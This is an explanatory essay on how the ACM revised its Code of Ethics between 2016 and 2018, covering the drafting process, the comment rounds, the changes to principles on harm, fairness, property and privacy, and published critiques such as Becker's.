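# How the Association for Computing Machinery revised its Code of Ethics, 2016–2018

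## Why ACM reopened its 1992 code and how it organised the work

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the oldest professional society in computing and has more than 100,000 members worldwide. On 22 June 2018 its governing body, the ACM Council, adopted a new Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct to replace its 1992 code. A volunteer Task Force led by Don Gotterbarn of East Tennessee State University had spent about two years on the text, publishing three drafts and taking comments on each.

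A professional code of ethics sets out what the members of a profession expect of one another. Doctors and lawyers who break theirs can lose the right to practise. Programmers need no certificate, as Catherine Flick noted in *Why Should We Care About Technology Ethics?* (2019), so ACM can expel a member but cannot stop that person from writing software. The code therefore has to influence conduct mainly in other ways. A member can consult it before a hard decision, a lecturer can teach from it, and an outsider can hold a company's engineers to it. ACM can also use it to judge complaints, though the 1992 code expressly made that purpose secondary.

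ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) looks after the code. The *ACM Code of Ethics* page from SIGUCCS, ACM's group for university computing services, lists COPE's duties as publicising and interpreting the code, educating members and recommending updates. COPE also handles complaints.

### The earlier codes

ACM first issued guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. In 1972 it issued a full code, which contained broad canons, ethical considerations under each canon, and disciplinary rules for members who violated the code.

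Thirteen authors, with Ronald Anderson as chair, wrote the 1992 code as 24 imperatives in the first person ("As an ACM member I will ..."), each with explanatory guidelines. The imperatives fall into four parts (ACM, 1992): eight general moral imperatives, eight professional responsibilities, six imperatives for people who lead organisations, and two on compliance.

The 1992 revision also changed the code's purpose, according to *Making a Positive Impact* (Brinkman, Gotterbarn and colleagues, 2016), the article that introduced Draft 1. ACM had used its code mainly to monitor members' behaviour, but from 1992 it emphasised teaching ethical principles and helping people to reason with them. It also dropped rules that tied members to particular technologies, since such rules go out of date.

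The 1992 code kept only one sentence on discipline, which allowed ACM to end the membership of someone guilty of "gross misconduct". In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under that code, but that "it didn't happen a lot".

### The case for a revision

The drafters' main argument was that computing had moved into places where it hardly existed in 1992. Back then, they recalled in *Making a Positive Impact*, a "smart car" had an automatic transmission and perhaps antilock brakes. By 2016 computers ran pacemakers and insulin pumps, and software took part in deciding whom to audit and who received a heart transplant. Software development had become global, and many developers had less individual control over what a project would do. ACM itself had become more international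 and needed a code to match. COPE, meanwhile, often received questions about how to apply the code, and in the last few years many of them had concerned artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics. (The drafters gave no count.)

Specific gaps in the 1992 code were a better reason to revise it than computing's wider reach. Wider reach made the code more important but did not show that its principles were wrong, since "Avoid harm to others" covers an insulin pump as well as a payroll system. The code had two imperatives on intellectual property but did not mention free or open source software. Its list of forbidden grounds for discrimination named only race, sex, religion, age, disability and national origin. Flick, who joined the drafting team after Draft 1, added that the language felt overbearing and that the enforcement policy was unfit for purpose.

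Some later criticism of the 1992 code goes too far. In *The What, How, and Why of a Code of Ethics*, a talk given after the launch, Flick described the old code as "all about following the rules" and its idea of security as locked doors and filing cabinets. Neither description fits the text, since imperative 2.3 allowed a member to break a law that lacked an adequate moral basis, and imperative 2.8 dealt with unauthorised access to networks, accounts and files. Flick also conceded that the 1992 code "still stands up for the most part", which seems fairer.

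The 1992 authors expected ACM to update the code's guidelines more often than its imperatives, so that the explanations would remain current while the principles stayed the same. ACM never did this on any scale, so by 2016 the drafters faced a quarter of a century of overdue updates in one project.

The Council charged COPE with the update, under the name Code 2018. The project had four aims:

- to go on documenting the responsibilities of computing professionals
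- to express the profession's consensus on ethical issues
- to give people a guide for making decisions
- to educate the public and aspiring professionals about what computing professionals owe

The list does not include enforcement, although the drafters eventually rewrote the compliance section. Expressing a consensus was the difficult aim, because the drafters had to find out what a very large and scattered profession thought.

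### Who wrote it

COPE planned an international group with expertise in codes of ethics, the social effects of computing, public policy, law and philosophy. ACM (2018) printed the membership twice in the booklet of the adopted code. Both lists include an executive committee of seven: Gotterbarn, Bo Brinkman, Catherine Flick, Michael Kirkpatrick, Keith Miller, Kate Vazansky and Marty Wolf. The list at the front has nineteen other members, and the list at the back has eighteen because it omits Julia Stoyanovich.

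Members of the wider group came from several fields. Michael Davis is a philosopher of professional ethics, Eugene Spafford specialises in computer security, and Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech studies online communities. Some members worked outside the United States, including Kai Kimppa in Finland and Simon Rogerson and Andrew McGettrick in Britain.

The executive committee, which did the writing, was much less international. Flick recalled "a very American-centric group of people" trying to write a code for the whole world, and gave the lack of any non-American as one reason for the invitation to join. Flick remained the only one of the seven members from outside the United States. *Rewriting the Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics*, De Montfort University's submission to Britain's national research assessment, dates the invitation to after ACM had published Draft 1 and collected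 the first comments. The university employed Flick and had good reason to emphasise Flick's part, but the order of events is clear. The article that called for "broad, intercultural professional ethics" therefore accompanied a draft from an all-American core group.

Task Force members Gotterbarn and Ronald Anderson had both worked on the 1992 code, Anderson as its chair. The booklet lists all seven executive members and four others from the Task Force on COPE, the committee that interprets the Code and hears complaints under it. Eleven of COPE's sixteen members therefore helped write the Code. They know what they meant by each phrase, but they may be slow to notice where the wording fails to convey it.

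Overlap with the Council is harder to establish because the booklet's Council roster dates from after the vote. It lists Cherri Pancake as president, but SC18's *ACM Elects Cherri M. Pancake as New President Effective July 1st* shows that she took office on 1 July 2018. On 22 June, when the code was adopted, the officers were still those named in ACM's *New Officers to Address Transformations in the Field* (2016): Vicki Hanson as president, Pancake as vice president and Elizabeth Churchill as secretary/treasurer. Hanson does not appear anywhere in the booklet.

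Spafford is the only person on both the Task Force and the printed Council roster, which lists Spafford as a member-at-large, a position with a four-year term. Spafford seems to have held the seat since 2016, which would mean that one of the Code's authors was on the Council when it approved the Code. If the term began only in 2018, Spafford joined the Council just after the vote.

### The plan and the calendar

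The plan was to repeat a cycle of drafting, review, comment and rewriting. After Draft 1, COPE expected to publish two more drafts at six-month intervals and then recommend a final text to the Council. The drafts appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's monthly magazine, each with an article explaining the changes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Draft 1 appears; the Task Force invites comments by email and through COPE's website |
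| 24 April 2017 | Draft 2 goes online, then into the May issue |
| 24 October 2017 | The drafters publish a journal article on the process and invite more feedback |
| 27 December 2017 | Draft 3 goes online, then into the January 2018 issue; the member survey accompanies it |
| 10 February 2018 | The last public comment period closes |
| 22 June 2018 | The ACM Council adopts the Code |
| 1 July 2018 | New ACM officers take over |
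| 17 July 2018 | ACM announces the Code |

The gaps between drafts were roughly five and eight months, so the project fell behind schedule in the middle but reached Draft 3 about a year after Draft 1, as planned. The online date for Draft 2 comes from the record for *Listening to Professional Voices* (Brinkman, Flick and colleagues, 2017), and the date for Draft 3 comes from the record for *ACM Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues, 2017). The October article is *Dynamic Technology Challenges Static Codes of Ethics* (Brinkman, Flick and colleagues, 2017).

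People had more ways to comment as the work went on. For Draft 2, Gotterbarn and colleagues collected comments through an online discussion site, email, focus groups, and workshops at the ETHICOMP conference on computing ethics and the SIGCSE conference on computer science education. For Draft 3, they kept the discussion site open to anyone and added an online survey for ACM members that asked about each principle separately.

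The survey reached by far the most people. De Montfort University reports about 4,500 responses from some 75,000 members who had agreed to receive email, a response rate of 6%. In 2019, Flick said that the survey went to all 100,000 members and that roughly 5,000 people answered 27 questions in their own words. The university's figures look more careful, but the response rate is low in both accounts.

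If 4,500 people each answered 27 open questions, they could produce more than 120,000 short answers. Flick did the qualitative analysis, and the executive committee met for weekends in Chicago to turn feedback into new drafts. The analysis, the rewriting and the Council's consideration had to fit into the nineteen weeks between the close of comments and the Council's vote.

### Amending in public

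ACM amended its 1992 code in rounds rather than commissioning a new one or putting a finished text to its members for a vote, and the result stayed close to the original. Like the 1992 code, Draft 1 had 24 imperatives. The adopted text has 25 principles in the same four parts, and several, such as "Be honest and trustworthy", kept their 1992 wording.

Amending the 1992 code rather than replacing it was sensible because most of it still worked. Teachers had built courses on the text, and members had agreed to it each time they renewed. Amendment also makes review easier, because commenters with little time can go straight to what has changed, which they can't do with a new document. The Task Force underlined its suggested additions in Draft 1, and ACM (2017) published Drafts 2 and 3 side by side.

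The drafters kept the structure of the 1992 code, and as a result they put one new rule where they probably would not have put it in a code written from scratch. Draft 1 introduced a paramountcy clause, which settles which obligation prevails when principles conflict. The drafters wanted the public good to be the deciding factor in every professional decision, but they put the clause at 3.4, in the section for managers, which began "As an ACM member and an organizational leader, I will". They later moved it to the top of that section, broadened the section's opening words and stated the priority in the preamble as well, but in the adopted text the clause is still a leadership principle.

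It is less clear whether members should have voted. The drafters' articles do not discuss a ballot. A vote would have given the Code a mandate and tested some of the drafters' judgments about members' opinions. Flick said that objections to the principle on discrimination came from "a very loud but tiny minority" and that the team "paid attention to it, and then we dismissed it". That is a defensible way to write a code of ethics, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of expressing a consensus. Nor can the size of the minority be judged from a self-selected 6%.

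A ballot would have done little to improve the text, because a vote against the 25 principles as a whole does not show which one needs fixing. Members also had a stake in the outcome, since much of the Code concerns what they owe to people outside ACM, who would have had no vote. Open comments gave the drafters reasons they could address in the next draft. Consultation was the better choice, though it should not be taken as proof of agreement.

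The process was weakest at the end. Gotterbarn and colleagues described the comments on Draft 3 as the final public round, but the executive committee then changed the text again, in places substantially, before it went to the Council. Ordinary members had no public chance to comment on the exact words that now bind them. A few weeks of comment on only the last changes would have given them that chance without much delay.

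## How the drafters answered comments on scope, fairness, property and privacy

Most of the available information about the comments comes from the drafters' summaries in the articles that accompanied Drafts 2 and 3. The summaries explain the drafters' reasons well but give almost no numbers, so readers can't tell how many people "some respondents" means. The original threads no longer appear on ACM's discussion site, which lists the Code 2018 project as complete, with no topics under it.

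ACM does not seem to have published the survey results for Draft 3 either. In *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) told an ACM audience that members had given "overwhelming assent", and that "disagree" sometimes meant that a member wanted stronger wording. That reading of "disagree" is plausible, but "agree" is just as hard to interpret without the underlying answers.

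### Who the Code addresses

In Draft 1 the Task Force kept the 1992 opening, "As an ACM member I will", and commenters pointed out that the text beneath it did not match. Some passages applied to everyone in computing, others only to ACM members, and a few only to members who were also computing professionals.

The Task Force chose to address the Code to all computing professionals, although ACM can discipline only its members. From Draft 2 onwards, the principles follow the words "A computing professional should", and only the compliance section still treats members separately. ACM's comparison of Drafts 2 and 3 shows that in Draft 2 the duty to obey the law still applied to "ACM members" and discrimination was still called a violation of "ACM policy". In Draft 3 the drafters changed these to "computing professionals" and "the Code".

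The wider audience makes sense because a careless programmer does the same damage with or without an ACM membership. But it also changed the nature of the Code. In *Making a Positive Impact*, the drafters had called it a social contract, which rested on the members' consent. People outside ACM have not given that consent, so for them the Code is a standard that others may hold them to.

The adopted definition is also too broad. Practitioners, instructors and students would have been enough, but the Preamble adds "influencers" and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". The last phrase would cover a surgeon who operates with a robot, who has little use for guidance on peer review of software.

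### "Must" and "should"

In Draft 2 the Task Force also renamed the numbered statements from "imperatives" to "principles". The drafters wanted readers to weigh them in varied situations, which is hard to do with a list of commands. The drafts also used "must" less often, going from more than two dozen times in Draft 1 to six in Draft 2 and four in Draft 3.

Some commenters were uneasy about how the drafters used "must" and "should". In *ACM Code of Ethics*, the article published with Draft 3, the drafters replied that principles can conflict. If a professional must follow two principles but can follow only one, either choice breaks the Code, even if one is ethically justified. With "should", one principle can yield to the other, and the professional can explain why.

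Suppose a programmer finds a security flaw in a product that thousands of people use. Under Draft 3, honesty called for full disclosure of the system's problems, while avoiding harm might have meant keeping quiet until a repair was ready. If both had been absolute duties, the programmer could not have complied. (In the adopted text the drafters eased this particular conflict by asking for disclosure "to the appropriate parties".)

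The drafters counted 76 uses of "should" in Draft 3 and three of "must". One was in the Preamble, where professionals "must always support the public good", and two were in Principle 2.3, on obeying rules. They missed a fourth in Principle 3.6, on retiring old systems, where the effect on stakeholders "must be" the primary consideration.

The adopted text has five, all in the guidance to Section 2:

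- Professionals must abide by the rules that apply to their work, unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to (2.3).
- Anyone who decides to break a rule must consider the consequences and accept responsibility (2.3).
- Professionals must report issues that might lead to major risk (2.5).
- A professional who lacks the expertise for a job must tell the employer or client (2.6).
- Anyone who breaks into a malicious system to stop it must take extraordinary precautions against harming others (2.8).

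The drafters' argument about conflict mostly doesn't undermine this list. The duty to report a major risk could conflict with an employer's secrecy policy, which counts as a rule under 2.3, but 2.3 has an exception for compelling ethical reasons. Someone revising a code could likewise check whether each "must" either has an exception or is unlikely to conflict with another "must".

In January 2018 the drafters defended the "must" in the Preamble as a reminder that the public good comes first. Surprisingly, the adopted Preamble drops it and says that professionals "should reflect upon the wider impacts of their work, consistently supporting the public good". Taken literally, this makes admitting to a gap in one's skills a firmer duty than supporting the public good. The change matters little in practice, because the Preamble still calls the public good "the paramount consideration". The Code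 also uses strong language without the word "must". Principle 1.4, for example, calls prejudicial discrimination "an explicit violation of the Code", which is as firm as anything in Section 2.

### The public good

In Draft 2, the drafters moved the paramountcy clause to the top of Section 3 to emphasize it more, but its wording mattered more than its position.

| Version | Principle | The public good in the principle | The public good in the Preamble |
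|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 3.4 | "a central concern" | "a primary consideration" |
| Draft 2 | 3.1 | "a central concern" | "a primary consideration" in one paragraph, "the paramount consideration" in another |
| Draft 3 | 3.1 | "the central concern" | "the primary consideration" and "the paramount consideration" |
| Adopted text | 3.1 | "the central concern" | "the primary consideration" and "the paramount consideration" |

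The drafters wanted the public good to be decisive when concerns conflict. In the first two drafts, they called it only "a" central concern, which does not settle a conflict because a deadline or a budget can be a central concern too. They corrected this in Draft 3 by changing "a" to "the". They also put the public good into the opening lines of the Preamble. According to a note in ACM's comparison, this position marks it as "the highest principle and main purpose of the Code".

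Some respondents to Draft 2 considered phrases such as "the public good" and "the good of society" too vague to mean anything. Others wanted the Code to recognise that there are many societies that differ in important ways.

In *ACM Code of Ethics*, the drafters set out four options: use a broad term for society, write for one or a few societies, try to list all the relevant societies, or leave society out. They kept the broad term for practical reasons and explained that "the public" means everyone affected. They wrote that people may disagree about what is good in a particular case but share a broad sense of good they can embrace and of evil they can shun.

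Of those four options, the drafters chose the right one. A code for a worldwide membership can't favour a few countries, and no list would ever be complete. But their answer establishes whose good counts, not how to weigh one group's good against another's, which is where professionals are most likely to need help. Suppose new booking software shortens the wait for most patients at a clinic but lengthens it for those without smartphones. Both supporters and opponents of the software can appeal to the public good.

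Principle 1.1 gives more guidance in such a case. In Draft 2 the drafters added that when the interests of groups conflict, the needs of the "least advantaged" deserve more attention and priority. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. The adopted text uses the looser phrase "those less advantaged", which still favours the patients without smartphones. Repeating that sentence under 3.1 would have been useful, because readers looking for the deciding rule are likely to turn there first.

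### Definitions and length

Commenters on Draft 1 had already asked for exact definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters refused because social values change, so a fixed definition would become outdated. They also reasoned that professionals, who have a duty under Principle 2.2 to maintain their skill in ethical reasoning, can use that skill to interpret such terms themselves. Both reasons reflected the drafters' view, held since Draft 1, that the Code is "not an algorithm" for solving ethical problems.

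The first reason is good. The second is weaker, because the Code also addresses students, who may be reading it to learn the skill that the drafters assume. The drafters were also inconsistent, since they defined "leader" and "rules" and gave a working definition of "harm" that they revised from draft to draft. The term that decides conflicts between principles is the least defined of the Code's main terms.

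The complaint continued after the Code was adopted. Ethics Alarms' *Comment Of The Day* came from a reader called Alex, an ACM member for 18 years, who had commented on earlier drafts and been "especially critical of the vagueness". Alex still welcomed the update because the old code was "pretty outdated". One blog comment can't show how many members agreed, but the view is reasonable.

Other commenters wanted a shorter Code, perhaps one that would fit on a business card. The drafters acknowledged in *ACM Code of Ethics* that some people will not read a long code. They still aimed for a middle length because computing professionals do many kinds of work and the guidance is meant to help them reason through problems. They hoped readers could give the text "a quick scan" but would also benefit from reading it carefully.

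The drafters were right to keep the guidance, because the heading "Avoid harm" doesn't explain what to do when a system is meant to cause harm, as a weapon is. Readers who want something short can read only the headings. ACM could have met most of the demand for a shorter version by printing the 25 headings on a single sheet, without changing the Code.

The drafters also declined to add rules for particular technologies, a complete cybersecurity standard, or due-process rules for members accused of violations. They thought these belonged in supporting documents, which are easier to change. That makes sense for material that dates quickly, but it meant deferring some commenters' requests to documents that had not yet been written.

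### Fairness and harassment

The 1992 heading of Principle 1.4 was "Be fair and take action not to discriminate". In Draft 1 the Task Force added "unfairly" at the end. *Making a Positive Impact* explained that "discrimination" can simply mean judgment, and that the drafters had only the unjust kind in mind. Nobody objects, for example, when a spam filter discriminates between wanted and unwanted mail.

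Commenters disliked the change more than the ambiguity it was meant to remove. "Unfairly" looked like a loophole, since people who discriminate usually believe they have a fair reason. In Draft 2 the Task Force restored the 1992 heading and addressed the ambiguity in the guidance, which forbids "prejudicial discrimination". This is a better solution because it still allows the spam filter, and hardly anyone will defend a decision by claiming that its prejudice was justified.

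The list of forbidden grounds for discrimination also grew. Draft 1 added colour, family status, gender identity, military status and sexual orientation, among others, and Draft 3 added labour union membership. Every version has a phrase such as "any other inappropriate factor", so the list can cover concerns that arise later.

Many commenters on Draft 1 asked for an explicit reference to harassment, especially sexual harassment. In Draft 2 the Task Force described sexual harassment as a form of discrimination that limits fair access to the places where it happens. The drafters wanted to correct the belief that harassment merely offends. For example, a student who avoids a laboratory because of a colleague's behaviour loses access to its equipment and teaching.

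Respondents to Draft 2 argued both for and against this emphasis, and the Task Force strengthened it. In Draft 3 the sentence covered every kind of harassment, in both virtual and physical spaces. The drafters added a positive duty to "build diverse teams and create safe, inclusive spaces for all people". They argued in *ACM Code of Ethics* that many harassment policies only prohibit conduct, and that people may also avoid places where they feel disrespected.

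ACM dropped that positive duty from the adopted text, which instead asks professionals to "foster fair participation of all people, including those of underrepresented groups". The new wording is easier to comply with, because a programmer with no say in hiring can give a colleague a fair hearing in a design review, even though they can't build a diverse team. It also avoids the phrase "safe spaces", which had become a slogan in arguments about universities.

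The rest of the principle became stricter. Harassment now includes "bullying, and other abuses of power and authority". The drafters added that even careful decision processes need some way to redress grievances. Professionals should also avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people".

Classing all of this as discrimination stretches the meaning of the word. A manager who bullies everyone equally abuses power but does not discriminate in any ordinary sense. The drafters partly acknowledged this by writing that harassment limits access "amongst other harms". A separate principle on the abuse of power would have been clearer, and would have let people who disagreed about diversity agree about bullying.

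### A published objection and the reply

The fullest surviving argument against the revision is Alexander Simonelis's *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, a letter to *Communications of the ACM* published on 21 February 2018, eleven days after the comment period closed. Simonelis called the changes "generally misguided" and urged members to reject them.

Simonelis, who wrote from Montreal, mainly objected that the drafters were giving members jobs for which they had no training or authority. Members would have to enforce hiring quotas without being personnel specialists, counter harassment without being lawyers or police officers, and ensure the public good without being elected. They would also have to encourage "social responsibilities" that nobody had defined. Simonelis wrote that ACM was a computing society, "not a society of activists for social justice". Simonelis also accused the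 drafters of neglecting security and hacking, "probably the greatest ethical hole in computing today".

Catherine Flick and Keith Miller replied for the drafters. They wrote that ACM treats ethical and social responsibility as part of being a professional. They added that lawyers and politicians do not always understand complex systems, and that computing professionals can help them do so. People already understand ideas such as harm and dignity, they wrote, and professionals can apply those ideas in technical decisions. Flick and Miller thought many of the claims rested on misreadings of the Code, and invited Simonelis to read it in more detail.

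The drafters were right about the misreadings but missed an opportunity by not identifying any. Draft 3 advises striving for diverse teams but sets no hiring quotas. It also adds a new principle on security, so the charge that it neglected security was unfair. The main objection confuses having a duty with having the power to enforce it on others. A programmer can avoid collecting data that a system doesn't need without having a law degree.

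Simonelis had a stronger case about the public good. Nobody elected the profession to decide what is good for society, and the drafters' broad definition leaves much to the judgment of the person applying it. The drafters would have given a stronger reply if they had said that, under the Code, professionals should consider the public's interests in their own work, while governments make the final decisions on policy. Principle 2.3 supports this reading, since it requires professionals to follow the law unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to.

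The drafters removed the phrase "safe, inclusive spaces" from the final text a few months later. It isn't clear whether the letter influenced that decision, because survey respondents may well have made the same point.

### Property and credit

In Draft 1 the Task Force merged two 1992 imperatives, on property rights and on credit for intellectual property, into "Honor intellectual property rights and give proper credit". In the guidance, it condemned unauthorised copying even where the law did not forbid it, but it also told members not to oppose fair uses of their own work and praised contributions to free and open source software.

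Criticism came from several sides of the argument over intellectual property, and the Task Force concluded that the term was too disputed to build a principle on. It looked for something that all sides could accept instead of taking one side or returning to the 1992 text. In Draft 2 the heading became a duty to "respect the work required" to produce new ideas, inventions and other creations. Creators decide how to protect or share their work, and other professionals respect the decision, which both a company that patents an invention and a volunteer who gives code away can accept.

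The new guidance in Drafts 2 and 3 was flawed, however, because it listed copyrights, patents and trade secrets as ways of giving creators credit. A trade secret does the opposite, since it works only while outsiders don't know what the creator has made. Under the adopted text, professionals should "credit the creators" and also respect copyrights, patents, trade secrets, licences and other forms of protection. The drafters thus restored the two separate duties of the 1992 code in a single sentence, which makes clear that crediting an author does not give permission to copy.

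The drafters also made the rule on shared work more precise. Draft 2 said members should avoid "misappropriation of a commons" but didn't explain the phrase. Under the adopted text, once someone has released work for public use, no professional should claim it as private property, not even its author. This clearly covers a developer who takes public-domain code and claims to own it.

### Privacy and the right to be forgotten

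In Draft 1 the drafters asked for procedures that let people review their personal data and correct mistakes. In Draft 2 they added a chance to opt out of automatic collection, and in Draft 3 they replaced opting out with informed consent. Under the consent rule, collection no longer goes ahead when a user does nothing.

The drafters explained in *ACM Code of Ethics* that, ideally, the user actively agrees to what data an organisation collects and how it uses them, and can later withdraw consent. Publishing a long privacy policy that hardly anyone can understand is not enough. The drafters endorsed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which began to apply in May 2018. Gotterbarn later told Xconomy that the privacy guidance intentionally follows the GDPR.

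One commenter suggested including the "right to be forgotten", the GDPR's right to have an organisation erase one's personal data. The drafters generally favoured the idea but declined the term because they considered it too closely tied to particular legislation and too hard to define briefly. Draft 3 instead allowed people to remove their data "where appropriate". This was sensible, because a plain description of the conduct can outlast the statute and doesn't bind the code to whatever courts later decide about the legal right.

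The adopted text goes further than that compromise. ACM now asks for policies that let people "review, obtain, correct inaccuracies in, and delete their personal data", without the qualifier "where appropriate". The drafters also added precautions against re-identification, which is working out who is behind supposedly anonymous records, often by combining them with other data.

Dropping the two-word qualifier was probably a mistake. The European right has exceptions, for example for records that the law requires an organisation to keep. A hospital or a tax office could not let people delete whatever they liked. The Code's wording has no such limit, so a professional has to find one elsewhere, either in the duty to follow the law under 2.3 or in the flexibility of "should".

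## Drafting the rules on harm and on systems that learn: a worked example

The drafters probably found harm a harder subject than privacy, because some computing professionals build systems meant to hurt people. The 1992 code prohibited any use of computing that harmed users, the public, employees or employers. The revised code allows professionals to cause harm intentionally if it is ethically justified and they minimize it.

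| Version | Examples of harm in Principle 1.2 | Harm done on purpose | What professionals should minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 code | "undesirable loss of information", property damage | Destroying files on purpose is a harmful action | Malfunctions |
| Draft 1 | Much the same | The same | Errors |
| Draft 2 | "unjustified death", "unjustified loss of information" | Not mentioned | Indirect harm |
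| Draft 3 | "unjustified physical or mental injury" | Allowed if "ethically justified" | Indirect and unintended harm |
| Adopted text | As in Draft 3 | As in Draft 3 | "all harm" |

In Draft 2 the drafters removed the outright prohibition and put "unjustified" before each example of harm. They explained in Communications of the ACM that causing harm is not always unethical, and mentioned self-defence and just war. So they were already allowing for deliberate harm, although the guidance did not say so openly until Draft 3.

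### Defence work

The drafters reported in *ACM Code of Ethics* that some respondents to Draft 2 thought the principle was inconsistent with military and police work, where people design some systems partly to cause harm. According to The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, a weapons designer employed by a government asked whether the job inherently violated the Code.

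In Draft 3 the drafters added a sentence about harm that is "an intentional part of the system". Those responsible must ensure that such harm is ethically justified, and must minimise unintended harm. The drafters explained in a footnote to ACM's comparison of the drafts that they wanted to make clear the Code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

That was a reasonable aim. If the Code had condemned all weapons work, a programmer on a missile-defence system would have violated it just by doing the job. ACM would also have taken a side on pacifism, about which its members surely disagree.

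But the new sentence doesn't excuse every defence project. In ACM's *Case Study* on automated weaponry, an invented contractor, Q Industries, makes robots and drones for armies and police forces. After protesters attack its machines, Q adds facial recognition, then automated tear gas, and finally agrees to develop lethal responses for several governments. ACM concludes that Q violated Principle 1.2, partly because its weapons would hurt or kill innocent people without due process.

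Several of Q's engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM considers both the engineers and the lawsuit justified, the latter because Principle 2.3 requires people who break a rule to accept responsibility. But that requirement doesn't show that the lawsuit is justified, because people can have a duty to accept a penalty that nobody ought to impose.

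### Becker's critique

The most detailed criticism of the principle appeared four months after the Council's vote. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, Becker (2018), of the University of Toronto, praised much of the revision but argued that the change to Principle 1.2 undermined the whole Code. Becker thought the change gave professionals "a license to justify for oneself unethical computing designs".

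One objection, from Becker, was that Draft 3 had no proportionality condition, a requirement that the good an action does should outweigh the harm. Becker argued that the drafters, by separating intended from unintended harm, had borrowed from the doctrine of double effect, which says that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not cause deliberately. That doctrine has always included a proportionality condition.

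Draft 3 also told professionals to minimise only unintended harm. Becker imagined a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. The hydrogen bomb's destruction is intended, so Principle 1.2 gave the team no reason to prefer the milder weapon.

The adopted text solves the problem of the two bombs, because the team must now minimise all harm. It still doesn't mention proportionality, which is a test of whether the goal is worth the harm. Even the least harmful way to reach a goal can fail that test. For example, if a film company sabotages the computers of people who share its films, the harm is out of proportion even if the company does it as gently as it can.

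The Code doesn't permit disproportionate harm, because the company must also show that its sabotage is "ethically justified", which it could hardly do without weighing the damage against the benefit. But Becker was right that the drafters should have stated a proportionality test, because they had self-defence and just war in mind, and proportionality is a standard condition of both.

Becker's best point is that the people responsible for a harmful system are also the ones who must ensure that the harm is justified, and their salaries and contracts may depend on what they decide. Becker compared them with academic researchers, who need approval from an independent ethics board once a study exceeds a certain level of risk.

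The adopted text did not change this, but it does contain other checks. Professionals should seek "peer and stakeholder review" whenever appropriate (2.4) and must report issues that might lead to major risk (2.5), and the Preamble calls for decisions that are accountable to everyone affected. Becker therefore went too far in writing that designers have "no need to seek justification externally", although none of these checks gives an outsider the power to veto a decision.

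Requiring outside approval for all intentional harm would be impractical, since most programmers have no board to ask. Boards can also miss technical risks. In another of the booklet's cases, a medical researcher wants to publish a tool that links anonymous records. ACM advises consulting the ethics board but warns that its members may not understand the danger. A narrower rule could have worked, requiring someone independent of the project to review the justification when a system is meant to injure people.

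Becker also found the definition of harm at odds with its examples. Harm means "negative consequences", but every example is something "unjustified". A designer could argue that a justified injury isn't harm and so needn't be minimised. But the sentence on intentional harm assumes that harm can be justified.

Becker was right about this too, and the adopted text has the same flaw. Once Draft 3 dealt with justified harm directly, the drafters no longer needed the word "unjustified" and could simply have deleted it. Other duties depend on the definition of harm. Draft 2 required professionals to report risks of "serious personal or social harm", but from Draft 3 they had to report any risk that might result in harm. If harm includes every negative consequence, that duty has no sensible limit.

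The alleged conflict with Principle 2.3 is much weaker. In Draft 3, a rule could be unethical if it had an inadequate moral basis or if it caused harm that people could reduce by breaking it. Becker reasoned that Principle 1.2 is itself a rule and is therefore unethical by the Code's own standard, on both grounds. But nobody had to break Principle 1.2 to reduce harm. Even under Draft 3, the team that chose the milder bomb would have complied with the principle.

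Becker also quoted 2.3 from Draft 3 rather than from the adopted Code. In the adopted version, "recognizable harm" can count against a rule even if breaking the rule would not reduce that harm. That test is easier to meet, so the argument still applies under the adopted wording. But it depends on showing that Principle 1.2 causes harm or lacks an adequate moral basis, which Becker's other objections were meant to show. Even if they succeeded, they would be a reason to challenge the principle, which the Code encourages in 4.1 by saying that professionals should contribute to improving its principles.

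Becker's remaining complaint about the text was that following "generally accepted best practices" is a low standard. The drafters had partly dealt with this by adding "unless there is a compelling ethical reason to do otherwise". Professionals may now depart from a bad practice, but the principle doesn't require them to improve it.

### What prompted the last fix

The drafters don't seem to have published a reply to Becker. Some of them responded informally that the Code had to include military personnel, but that does not address proportionality or outside review. Becker also sent ACM's ethics team a detailed argument in July 2018 and received no response.

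Becker suggested that an earlier protest had worked. In a footnote, Becker wrote that the requirement to minimise all harm appeared "following a Twitter thread posted in June 2018", but added that the cause of the change was unclear. But the paper's reference list dates the thread to July. The cited post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 5 July 2018.

The Council had adopted the Code on 22 June, thirteen days earlier. If it voted on the wording that ACM later published, the cited post cannot have caused the change. Becker could still be right if there was an earlier thread in June that the paper doesn't cite, or if ACM edited the text between the vote and the announcement on 17 July. The second possibility would be serious, because ACM would have altered a rule after its Council had approved it, and the order of events alone is not enough evidence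 for that.

The copy of the Code given to the Council would settle the question. Without it, the most likely explanation is that the drafters made the change while revising Draft 3 after the comment period, perhaps because someone else had noticed the same gap. ACM's case studies still follow Draft 3's wording, which suggests that the change came late.

### A worm against a criminal web host

The first case in the booklet concerns Rogue Services, an invented company that hosts websites and promises to keep them online "no matter what". Some of its clients are ordinary shops, but most deal in spam and malicious software. Rogue refuses to intervene, and its country's laws don't adequately prohibit what it does. A team of security companies and government organisations therefore creates a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the malicious services.

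The answer was simple under the 1992 code, which counted the intentional destruction of files as harmful and forbade anyone to enter a system without permission. Under the adopted Code, which also relaxed the rule on unauthorised access, the team has to make an argument.

ACM's analysis begins with the people affected: the victims of the malicious software, the shops, and users of other networks if the worm escapes. ACM accepts the worm's purpose because stopping the harm to the victims is consistent with the duty in Principle 1.1 to contribute to human well-being. But the team must confine the worm to Rogue's systems and take extra precautions to protect the shops' data. It should also attack only after other approaches have failed.

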